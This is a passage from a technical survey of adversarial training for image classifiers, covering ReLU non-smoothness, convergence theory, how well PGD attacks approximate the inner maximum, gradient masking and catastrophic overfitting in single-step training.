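The ReLU and max-pooling columns are not directly comparable, because Boustany counted only differences above a threshold meant to exclude rounding noise. For ReLU, very few batches showed a difference, but the differences that occurred were large. At 32 bits, the median difference between the two gradients was 25 times the length of the gradient computed with ReLU′(0) = 0. For max-pooling, most differences were tiny, and in a small MNIST network about 99% were near machine precision.

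The convention seems to have little effect on the finished network. Bertoin and colleagues first reported that values other than 0 for ReLU′(0) lowered test accuracy, but according to Boustany, their 2023 erratum describes the effect as much weaker. Boustany trained networks with a range of max-pooling derivatives, including the library's choice and the equal split, and found no effect on training loss or accuracy at realistic settings. To destabilise training, he had to use a derivative thousands of times larger than any subgradient. These runs all used ordinary training, so they did not test whether the convention affects an attack.

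### Crossing a kink without landing on it

A step has positive length, so the weights can cross a kink without ever landing on it. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, analyses this for a single neuron with loss ½(ReLU(wx + b) − y)². With x = 1 and y = 1, if w + b is negative, the unit is off and the gradient with respect to (w,b) is (0,0). If w + b is positive, the gradient is (w + b − 1)(1,1), which is close to (−1,−1) near the kink.

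Now compare the weights (−ε,−ε) and (ε,ε), with ε here standing for any small number. Neither point is on the kink, and software computes the correct gradient at both. The change in the gradient divided by the distance between the points is

(1 − 2ε)/(2ε),

which is 499 for ε = 0.001 and grows without limit as ε shrinks. No constant L can bound it, so the loss is not smooth. Katende notes that larger networks have the same jumps wherever a unit switches. The result does not imply that training is unstable, and the loss can still be smooth in a region where no unit switches.

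Whether a jump in the gradient harms descent depends on which way the loss bends at the kink. The proof of the SGD theorem uses smoothness only to bound the loss above by a parabola. In Katende's example, the loss as a function of s = w + b is ½ for negative s and ½(s − 1)² for positive s, so its slope drops from 0 to −1 at the kink. A step that crosses such a kink from the flat side can only do better than the gradient predicts, and the parabola bound still holds with L = 1.

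An upward kink, where the slope increases, breaks the bound. Two ReLU units are enough to make one, since ReLU(θ) + ReLU(−θ) = |θ|.

When g is smooth, ties between perturbations create only upward kinks in the robust loss φ, because φ is a maximum. ReLU and max-pooling can create both upward and downward kinks, since a negative weight in a later layer turns an upward kink into a downward one. Downward kinks also rule out the theorems for *weakly convex* functions, which become convex when a large enough multiple of the squared norm is added. In *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018) list convergence rates for convex, smooth and weakly convex functions, and point out that even (1 − max{x,0})² is outside all three classes. That function is twice the loss in Katende's example.

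### Convergence on tame functions

Davis and colleagues showed that *tameness*, a property that ReLU networks do have, is enough for convergence. Roughly, a function is tame if its graph divides into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together in a regular way. Polynomials, exponentials, logarithms, ReLU and maxima are all tame, and so are the network functions built from them. Tameness rules out pathological cases such as a function whose Clarke subdifferential is the unit interval at every point, so that every point counts as stationary.

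Their theorem concerns the stochastic subgradient method, which is SGD with an element of the Clarke subdifferential in place of the gradient. It has three main conditions:

- The step sizes ηₖ shrink, but not too fast: their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The choice ηₖ = 1/k works.
- The weights stay bounded throughout the run.
- The noise averages to zero at each step, and its variance is bounded wherever the weights are bounded.

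Then, with probability one, the loss converges and every limit point of the weights is a stationary point.

The proof does not require the loss to fall at every step. As the steps shrink, the weights follow more and more closely a continuous path that always moves against some subgradient. Tame functions obey a chain rule along such paths, with the consequence that

f(x(0)) − f(x(t)) = ∫₀ᵗ dist(0, ∂f(x(s)))² ds,

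where ∂f is the Clarke subdifferential and dist is the distance from zero to its nearest element. The loss therefore falls steadily along the path until it reaches a stationary point. An individual step may overshoot an upward kink and raise the loss, but the overshoots shrink with the step size.

The theorem assumes true Clarke subgradients, which software does not always return. Bolte and Pauwels proved a version for mini-batch SGD that uses the output of backpropagation instead. They also assume bounded weights, and their step sizes must shrink faster than 1/log k. The limit points are stationary in a weaker sense, defined by conservative fields.

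Neither result gives a convergence rate like the one the SGD theorem gives for smooth functions. For tame functions in general, Davis and colleagues guarantee convergence only in the limit. Boundedness is also an assumption about the run, though a trainer can enforce it by restricting the weights to a bounded set or, in some cases, by adding a penalty that grows fast enough with their size. Both theorems are about ordinary training. To extend them to adversarial training, we would treat φ as the function to minimise, but an attack that stops short of the maximum does not give subgradients of φ.

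### How far do the guarantees reach in practice?

Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, argues against the common view that these theorems make non-differentiability harmless. One of his objections is that many training scripts cut the step size by a constant factor at fixed intervals, so the step sizes have a finite sum. If the step size starts at η and falls tenfold every N steps, the sum is at most about 1.11Nη, however long training continues. If no gradient is longer than G, the weights can never move further than about 1.11NηG from where they began, which may not be far enough to reach a stationary point.

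Mądry and colleagues also reduced the step size abruptly on CIFAR10, and the adversarial training loss dropped sharply each time. Smaller steps would lower the loss whether the weights had been bouncing across kinks or sampling noise had been keeping it high, so we can't infer the cause from the drops.

Kumar's example of such bouncing has no noise. Two weights both start at 0.5053, and training minimises λ times the sum of their absolute values with a step size of 0.01. For λ = 1, both weights end up alternating between 0.0053 and −0.0047. For λ = 100, they alternate between 0.5053 and −0.4947. The stronger penalty on large weights leaves the weights about a hundred times larger, because the slope next to the kink is a hundred times steeper and does not shrink as the weights approach the minimum.

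Kinks in the loss matter more if minima often lie at them, and Laurent and von Brecht, whom Kumar quotes, wrote in 2018 that "local minima of ReLU networks are generically nondifferentiable". In that case, training with a constant step size may keep the weights moving around a minimum without converging to it.

Kumar also expects kinks to slow training down. For convex functions, the standard bounds on the steps needed to get within ε of the minimum value are of order 1/ε if the function is smooth and 1/ε² if it has kinks. Ignoring constants, the bounds for an error of 0.01 are 100 steps for a smooth function and 10,000 for one with kinks. But these are worst-case bounds and network losses are not convex, so they do not show that a particular ReLU network trains slowly.

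Kumar's experiments only partly support the prediction. He trained convolutional networks of two depths with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. Without batch normalisation, the GELU networks reduced the training loss faster, especially the deeper one. With batch normalisation, the difference disappeared. He also tried softplus, (1/β)log(1 + exp(βz)), a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. With β = 100 it trained faster than ReLU, but with β = 1,000 it trained more slowly, so removing the kink does not by itself make training fast. Kumar has no explanation for the slower training at β = 1,000.

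### Replacing ReLU with a smooth function

Smoothing the activation can remove the kinks altogether, and *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) does this to make a theoretical analysis possible. Its activation is zero for negative z, equals z³/(3ϱ²) from zero up to a small threshold ϱ, and is then a straight line of slope 1. The slope rises from 0 to 1 over a distance ϱ, so its rate of change reaches 2/ϱ, or 200 for ϱ = 0.01.

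Katende proves that the smoothness constant L of the loss grows without limit for any sequence of smooth activations that approaches ReLU. The largest step size that the SGD theorem permits, 1/L, therefore shrinks to zero, so a guarantee for a smoothed network cannot simply carry over to the ReLU network it approximates.

In practice, smooth activations may help for a different reason. Xie and colleagues argue in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) that ReLU weakens adversarial training. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, against PGD attacks. With ReLU, it classified 68.8% of unaltered images correctly and 33.0% of attacked ones. They then replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation only in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Robustness improved when they did this for the attack, and also when they did it for the weight update.

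The measure-zero argument does not predict this. With ReLU in the forward pass, the ordinary backward pass already gives the true gradient almost everywhere, and the smooth backward pass replaces it with an approximation. One possible explanation is that the true gradient describes the loss only up to the nearest kink, while the approximation partly reflects units that are about to switch. The approximation might then work better for an attack step or a weight update that crosses many kinks. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out others.

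Later evidence is less direct. DDi outpaced PGD training early on in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, but not in networks with ReLU and batch normalisation. In Kumar's comparison, batch normalisation removed the advantage of GELU, but this was measured by training loss without any attack. Neither experiment repeats the one on ResNet-50, but both suggest that the value of a smooth activation depends on the rest of the network.

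*Smooth Adversarial Training* also uses "smooth" in a weaker sense than the SGD theorem does. It requires only a continuous derivative, whereas the theorem needs a derivative that changes at a bounded rate. Even an activation that meets this stricter condition makes only g smooth, not φ.

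## How close do attacks come to the true inner maximum?

Even when the loss has no kinks, a weight update is guaranteed to follow the gradient of φ only if the attack has found a maximiser. The attack's shortfall, τ, is φ(θ) minus the loss at the perturbation it returned. Researchers can compute that loss, but they don't know φ(θ) for large networks, so they have had to estimate τ indirectly.

### The shape of the inner problem

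Hold the weights fixed and vary the perturbation. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off and no max-pooling unit changes which value it passes on, every layer computes an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. A set of inputs on which all these choices stay the same is an *activation region*. Inside one, the *logits*, the raw scores that the last layer gives to the classes, have the form z = Aδ + b. The cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

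g = log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − z_y.

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and subtracting a linear term keeps it convex, so the loss is convex in δ within each activation region. A convex function's value at the midpoint of a segment is never above the average of its values at the two ends, so no point inside a region can have a higher loss than all its neighbours. A strict local maximum can therefore lie only on a kink or on the boundary of the perturbation set.

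This is bad news for gradient ascent, which is reliable on concave functions. If the whole ℓ∞ ball lay in one activation region, the loss would reach its maximum at a corner, where every pixel has changed by the full ε. But a 784-pixel MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and many of them can be local maxima. (With only two classes, the loss would depend on a single affine function of δ, and FGSM would find the best corner.)

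One dimension is enough to show what can go wrong. Let

g(δ) = ReLU(δ) + 3ReLU(−δ − 0.5), with δ between −1 and 1.

The loss is 1.5 at the left end, falls to zero at δ = −0.5, stays there until δ = 0 and then rises to 1 at the right end. If PGD starts from a uniformly random point and takes small steps, the result depends only on where it starts:

| Starting point | Probability | Where PGD ends | Loss |
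|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 1/4 | δ = −1 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 1/4 | where it started | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 | δ = 1 | 1 |

One run finds the true maximum with probability 1/4. Twenty independent runs all miss it with probability (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%, so running the attack with that many random restarts almost always finds it.

### Restarts in high dimension

Now suppose that the loss is a sum of 784 copies of this function, one for each pixel of a digit. The maximum is 784 × 1.5 = 1,176. A run of PGD reaches it only if every pixel starts in the right quarter of its range. The probability of this is 4⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁷², which is too small for restarts to help.

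A pixel contributes 0.875 on average, so a typical run ends near 686, with a standard deviation of about 15. The best of 100,000 runs would reach only about 750, which is lower than every strict local maximum, because each pixel contributes at least 1 at those points. The true maximum would be more than 400 units above the typical result. The results would still look reassuring, because a histogram of them would show one narrow peak with no outliers.

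Mądry and colleagues saw a narrow peak of this kind in their restart experiments, which used the same number of runs per picture. They concluded that the inner problem is tractable for gradient methods, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with much larger values might exist. The sum of 784 functions shows that random starts can miss better maxima even when those maxima are not rare. That sum is an artificial loss in which no pixel affects another, and trained networks may behave better. Still, a narrow distribution of results is only weak evidence that PGD has not missed better maxima.

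Their accuracy figures also leave some room for stronger attacks. Their robust MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against the training attack, which used 40 steps and one start, but only 89.3% against an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The training attack therefore missed more than a third of the digits that the longer attack turned into errors. This is compatible with the narrow histograms, since a small rise in the loss can change the answer on a borderline digit. On CIFAR10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and other settings lowered it little further.

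### Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard

No efficient method is likely to find the exact maximum for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear constraints and produces an output that meets another. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a fast method for finding solutions would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

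The proof translates a problem from logic, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of n clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and write the negation of x as 1 − x. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU unit computes

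1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The sum over all clauses equals n exactly when the choice satisfies the formula.

An attacker, however, may also choose fractions, and setting every variable to ½ makes every clause equal to 1. Katz and colleagues add units that are supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1, but the condition they impose also admits ½. A small penalty repairs the argument. For each variable, subtract

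ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which for x between 0 and 1 is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Call the resulting output F. If the formula has a solution, F reaches n. If it has none, round every input to 0 or 1, and some clause must be false. Before rounding, its three terms added up to no more than the distances that the rounding removed, and F subtracts at least that much. So F is at most n − 1.

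The inputs of F fill an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point with all coordinates ½, so maximising F is an inner maximisation of the kind that adversarial training needs. Approximating the maximum is not always easier than finding it exactly. Because of the gap between n and n − 1, an attack guaranteed to come within less than 1 of the maximum of F would decide every 3-SAT formula.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem stays hard even for networks with one layer and simple limits on input and output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) fills a gap in the original proof that the problem is in NP by bounding how many digits a solution can need, and extends that proof to all piecewise linear activations.

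NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The networks in the proof encode logical puzzles, and a network trained on images may be much easier to attack, or its inner maximum easier to compute exactly.

### Comparing attacks with exact solvers

On small networks we can measure what an attack misses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote the network as a set of linear constraints together with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU unit has input x between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output y. Its constraints are

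y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. If a = 0, they force y = 0, and if a = 1, they force y = x. A standard solver then either finds a perturbation that changes the network's answer or proves that none exists.

With n units there could be 2ⁿ combinations to check, but most units never switch within a small perturbation set. In one network with 400 ReLU units, the solver could fix all but about 55 in advance for a typical digit, and it took less than four seconds per digit. It settled every test digit for the five networks below. The first was trained with PGD. The others share one convolutional design and were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, with a separate network for each ε.

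| Training | ε | Errors PGD found | True errors | Share PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 7% |
| Upper bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| Upper bound | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| Upper bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| Upper bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

PGD came close for small perturbations and missed more as ε grew. We can't say whether the same trend holds for networks trained with PGD, because Tjeng and colleagues tested those only at ε = 0.1. On their PGD-trained convolutional network, PGD found an error of 4.10%, but the solver timed out on some digits and could only show that the true error was between 4.21% and 7.21%.

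These percentages count wrong answers and do not give τ. PGD was much more likely to fail on a digit whose nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. In such cases the attack may have fallen only slightly short of the maximum loss, but by enough that the network still answered correctly.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the changes found by an attack with the smallest changes that exist. Instead of PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They ran it on ten MNIST digits with nine wrong labels each, against a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, and then used the Reluplex solver to look for the true minimum. On a version of the network trained with PGD, the solver finished 81 of the 90 cases. The attack's changes averaged 0.211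 in the ℓ∞ norm, and the true minimum averaged 0.193.

Many cases were much worse than the average. The true minimum was often 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, and for one digit, a 9, the gap reached 47%. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradients that initially led away from the best solution. Even in this tiny network, starting from a random nearby point did not help much, but the attack found the true solution after a small step towards it.

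In the 35 cases from the same experiment that the solver finished for both versions of the network, PGD training raised the true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. So training against an imperfect attack still produced real robustness, at least on these digits.

### What theory says about gradient attacks

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that gradient ascent reaches a local maximum in one setting. The network has two layers, random weights and smooth softplus units, and the loss is the squared error. The perturbation set is a small ℓ2 ball, and the width must grow at least as fast as the 5/2 power of the input dimension. With high probability, the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so every step raises the loss until the perturbation reaches the surface. The surface has no saddle points where the attack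 could get stuck. With a small enough step size η, the attack comes within a distance of order √η of a local maximum after on the order of 1/η² steps.

The theorem covers only the start of training, when the weights are still random, and its maximum is local. Deng and colleagues also found that the local maxima had more similar values when the inputs were smaller and ε was reduced with them. That would partly explain the narrow histograms, but the finding comes from a setting without kinks.

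A stronger conclusion holds if the network is nearly linear around the input. Let f be the output that the attacker wants to raise, and suppose that within distance R of the input its gradient never differs from the gradient at the input by more than κ. Over that distance, the linear approximation is wrong by at most κR. A single step of length R along the gradient maximises the linear approximation, so it falls short of the *global* maximum of f within distance R by at most 2κR, without any search for local maxima.

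Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that, with high probability, one gradient step of constant length is enough to change the sign of a random network's output. This is because, for an input with d entries and length √d, with high probability the output is at most of constant size, the gradient has at least constant length, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. Relative to the input, the change is of order 1/√d, which is about 2%, up to a constant factor, for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR10 picture.

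The result also holds for ReLU, even though the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches. Bubeck and colleagues show that a short move switches only a small fraction of the units, and that each has little influence on the total. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the single-step result to a wider range of activations. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extend it to any fixed number of layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*.

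Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves near-linearity. Results from Mądry and colleagues suggest that, for adversarially trained networks, near-linearity does not hold across the whole perturbation set. On CIFAR10, their network kept 56.1% accuracy against single-step FGSM but 45.8% against 20-step PGD. If the loss had been linear up to ε, FGSM would have lowered accuracy as much as PGD did.

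### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because of *gradient masking*, where the network provides no useful gradient even though adversarial examples exist nearby. A simple way to cause it is to multiply all the logits by 1,000. This changes none of the network's answers, so the same perturbations still fool it. But if the correct logit used to lead by 0.2, it now leads by 200, and the slope of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to about e⁻²⁰⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so FGSM and PGD never move, and the network seems robust to both. Overconfidence similarly hid the weakness of the language model that Raina and colleagues trained with DDi.

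Gradient masking has misled many researchers. According to Carlini and colleagues, new attacks had already broken more than half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018. Tjeng and colleagues note that several of these attacks worked by getting around masked gradients. Adversarial training with PGD was among the strongest defences in the same tests.

One check is to make adversarial examples on a different network and see whether they fool the original network more often than examples made with its own gradients. If they do, its gradients are probably masked, meaning they don't lead the attack to the stronger examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues tried this on their MNIST network. Examples from an independently trained copy left its accuracy at 95.7%, against 89.3% for PGD on the network itself. This is evidence against masking, although it can't rule out adversarial examples that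 both attacks miss.

Another precaution is to combine attacks that fail in different ways. AutoAttack, a popular package, includes a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It also includes FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and Square Attack, which is a random search. Square Attack is weaker than the PGD variant on most networks, but masking cannot stop it because it uses no gradients. A picture counts as robust only if every attack fails, so adding an attack can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

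Even this is only a bound. Liang and colleagues gave two of AutoAttack's methods more steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and found that the default limits mostly stopped the search too early. The number of steps needed varied from image to image, and even limits of 500 and 1,000 steps were sometimes too low. An attack therefore needs a check for whether its search has finished.

### The first-order stationary condition

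Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed such a test, which they call the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It is the largest increase in the loss that the current gradient predicts for any move within the perturbation set:

c(δ) = max over δ′ in S of (δ′ − δ)·∇_δ g(θ,δ).

For an ℓ∞ ball, the best δ′ moves every pixel to whichever end of its range the gradient favours. Write ∇ᵢ for the gradient with respect to pixel i. Then

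c(δ) = Σᵢ (ε|∇ᵢ| − δᵢ∇ᵢ).

No term is negative, and a term is zero only if the gradient for that pixel is zero or the pixel is already at the favoured end. Suppose that ε = 0.1, the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) and the perturbation so far is (0.1, −0.1, 0). The first two pixels are already at their favoured ends, so they contribute nothing. The third contributes 0.05, so c = 0.05. Computing c requires only the gradient that PGD needs anyway.

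When c is zero, no allowed move raises the loss to first order, but the attack may not have found the maximum. In the one-dimensional example above, c is zero at δ = −1, where the loss is 1.5, at δ = 1, where it is 1, and everywhere strictly between −0.5 and 0, where the loss is at its minimum of 0. Masked gradients also pass the test, because c is zero whenever the gradient is zero.

How c relates to τ depends on the curvature of the loss. If g is concave in δ, it lies below its linear approximation, so no perturbation can raise the loss by more than c, and τ ≤ c. If g is convex, it lies above the approximation, so τ ≥ c. Cross-entropy is convex inside an activation region. So if the whole perturbation set lies within one region, c is a lower bound on the shortfall τ, but we want an upper bound.

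In experiments, FOSC is a good measure of whether PGD is still increasing the loss. Wang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR10 network with ten steps of PGD and grouped the results by FOSC value. Groups with smaller values had higher average loss and lower accuracy, and the relationship was nearly linear. But when they followed 20 individual images, FOSC fell towards zero for all of them while the losses levelled off at very different values. They also use FOSC in a convergence theorem for adversarial training as a whole.

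The measurements also suggest that attacks converge less well as training goes on. Values of c were much lower early in training than later, when less than 30% of the perturbations had a value below 0.1. The rest may still have been close to a maximum, because kinks can make c too large as well as too small. For example, two ReLU units can compute the loss g(δ) = −|δ| for δ between −1 and 1. At δ = 0.001 the loss is only 0.001 below its maximum, but the slope is −1 and c is 1.001.

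## What happens in practice when networks are trained this way?

Mądry and colleagues took the steady fall in the loss on perturbed images as evidence that PGD training was solving the min-max problem. The method needs a large enough network, however. Some of their small networks learned to give every image the same label when trained against PGD, even though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. Wider networks reached a lower final loss. Liu and colleagues note in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that training error under attack drops almost to zero when the network is large enough. For example, versions of ResNet-32 three and ten times the usual width have reached close to 100% accuracy on attacked training images.

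The recorded loss is φ(θ) − τ, where τ is the attack's shortfall, so it also falls when the attack gets worse and τ grows. For networks trained with PGD, longer attacks lower the measured accuracy by only a few points, so most of the fall in recorded loss probably reflects a real fall in φ(θ). With a weaker attack, the growth of τ can account for the whole fall in recorded loss.

### Training against a single-step attack

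Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR10 network in three ways and measured its accuracy on test pictures:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained against FGSM had no robustness to PGD. It was also more accurate on pictures attacked with FGSM than on unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about the label, and a network can learn to use that information. Mądry and colleagues found FGSM adequate for small ε, because the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD found similar perturbations.

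Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure *catastrophic overfitting* in *Fast is Better than Free*. It is usually sudden. In one run that Pan (2026) describes in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

The usual explanation is that early in training, the loss is almost linear in δ over the perturbation set, so FGSM lands close to the maximum, and lowering the loss there also lowers φ. But the weight update lowers the loss only at the end of the FGSM step, and it can do this by bending the loss so that it rises and then falls before the step ends. FGSM then steps past the peak, so training gets no signal to lower it, and the next update can bend the loss further.

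A one-pixel example shows the whole process. Suppose the attacker can only brighten the pixel, by δ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

g(θ,δ) = 1 + δ + θ(3δ − 4δ²).

At θ = 0 this is linear. FGSM starts at δ = 0, where the slope is positive, and steps to δ = 1, where the loss is 2 − θ. Every update therefore raises θ by η.

| θ | Loss FGSM finds | True maximum φ | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | δ = 1 |
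| 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.75 | δ = 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | δ = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.53 | δ = 0.44 |

At first, both φ and the recorded loss fall. Once θ passes 1/3, φ rises while the recorded loss keeps falling to zero. Training with an exact attack would settle at θ = 1/3, because the weight gradient at the maximiser is zero there.

### Remedies and their cost

The remedy that takes the least compute is to start FGSM from a random point in the perturbation set. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR10 networks with ε = 8/255 and tested them against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Accuracy rose from 0.00% with a zero start to 44.01% with a random start. Lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%. A step that long moves every pixel to one end of its allowed range, wherever it starts. Training with random-start FGSM took about 12 minutes, while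 seven-step PGD with the same time-saving techniques took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%.

The one-pixel example behaves in the same way. At θ = 1 the loss peaks at δ = 0.5. Suppose the attack starts at a random δ and takes a step of length 0.5. This is half the width of the interval, just as ε is half the width of a pixel's usual range. Starts below the peak move up and starts above it move down, so the attack is equally likely to end anywhere in the interval. The average weight gradient is then 1/6, and training lowers θ back towards the minimum of φ. With a step of length 1, every run ends at δ = 0 or δ = 1, so the average gradient is −1/2 and θ keeps rising.

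Random starts do not always prevent a collapse. A later variant, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise and, according to *SORA* (2026), leaves out the clipping step. *Gradient alignment* instead adds a penalty to the training loss when the input gradients at neighbouring points point in different directions, which directly discourages the bending. Because the penalty depends on these gradients, computing its effect on the weights requires differentiating twice.

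Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods on the same network, ResNet-18, with the same training schedule and no extra data. They trained each network three times and tested it with AutoAttack. Some of their CIFAR10 results are:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
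| N-FGSM | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 min |
| Gradient alignment | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

For every run, Pan and Yao kept the network that did best against PGD on held-out images, so FGSM training could have collapsed later and still scored the 37.3% in the first row. In these results, N-FGSM gives almost the same accuracy as gradient alignment in a third of the time.

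Another approach is to strengthen the attack only when necessary. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) uses the Frank–Wolfe attack, in which the length of the perturbation indicates whether a stronger attack is needed. Each step moves the perturbation part of the way towards the corner of the perturbation set given by the signs of the gradient, so the final perturbation is a weighted average of these corners. If no sign changes between steps, the corners coincide and the perturbation has the greatest possible Euclidean length, ε√d for d pixels. Each sign that flips makes it shorter, so a short perturbation indicates that the loss is far from linear.

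In networks that had collapsed, more than 30% of the signs flipped between the first and second steps, compared with as few as 10% in robust networks. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts check the average length on the first few batches of each epoch. They add two attack steps if it is below a threshold and halve the number of steps if it is above. Their method reached 45.09% under AutoAttack in 16.9 minutes, compared with 45.38% in 49.8 minutes for ten-step PGD. A method that keeps a single step but adapts its length reached 39.65%, and gradient alignment reached 36.42%. The gradient alignment result is more than 11 points below the one in the benchmark, so the training setup matters a lot. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts fine-tuned pretrained networks for 30 epochs and had to use a lower learning rate for gradient alignment.

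### What changes during a collapse

To examine the collapse more closely, Pan retrained a ResNet-18 against FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between the last checkpoint before the collapse and the next one, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two attacks no longer pointed in similar directions. More frequent measurements showed the cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. This order of events fits the usual explanation, in which FGSM first stops finding damaging perturbations and robustness then disappears.

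Weak attacks did not reveal the collapse. Accuracy under an attack of three small PGD steps appeared to rise to 86%, because the network's gradients were now masked.

Another of Pan's measurements fits the usual explanation less well. Pan kept a running average of the weights, moving it 0.05% of the way towards the current weights at each batch. The average stayed robust throughout the event. Pan then followed a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack along the way. PGD accuracy fell by 69–77%, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level and was no lower at the end. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapsed region because the training loss is too flat to keep them out, rather than because the loss is lower there.

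In the one-pixel example, by contrast, more bending always lowers the training loss. Label smoothing, which Pan's runs used, may partly explain the difference. It trains the network towards softened labels, which keeps the loss well above zero even for ideal answers and could hide a modest decrease. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers an account closer to the usual one. It compares the perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that a network learns to associate with a particular answer. This would explain how a network can be more accurate on FGSM pictures than on unaltered ones. Both accounts could be right if the loss is flat when the collapse begins and falls as the network learns to use the trigger.

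Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out pictures drops more than 8 points below its best. He combined this with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. Without resets, that method collapsed in two of four CIFAR10 runs. With resets, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as PGD with averaged weights. But three of those four runs never triggered a reset, and four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by an epoch, and accuracy ended at 7.94%. Resets do not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

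Newer methods can still collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the FGSM step with one that adapts to the shape of the gradient. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the new step avoided a collapse that occurred with FGSM at epoch 37. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, training with the new step alone collapsed late at one setting. The reported accuracy does not reflect this collapse because the selection rule picked an earlier epoch.

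### How a larger ε changes the loss landscape

Even a strong attack makes the weights harder to optimise as ε grows. Liu and colleagues give a bound that shows why. Suppose that g is smooth in the weights with constant L, and that its weight gradient changes by at most K times the distance between two perturbations. Then

‖∇φ(θ) − ∇φ(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ + 2εK.

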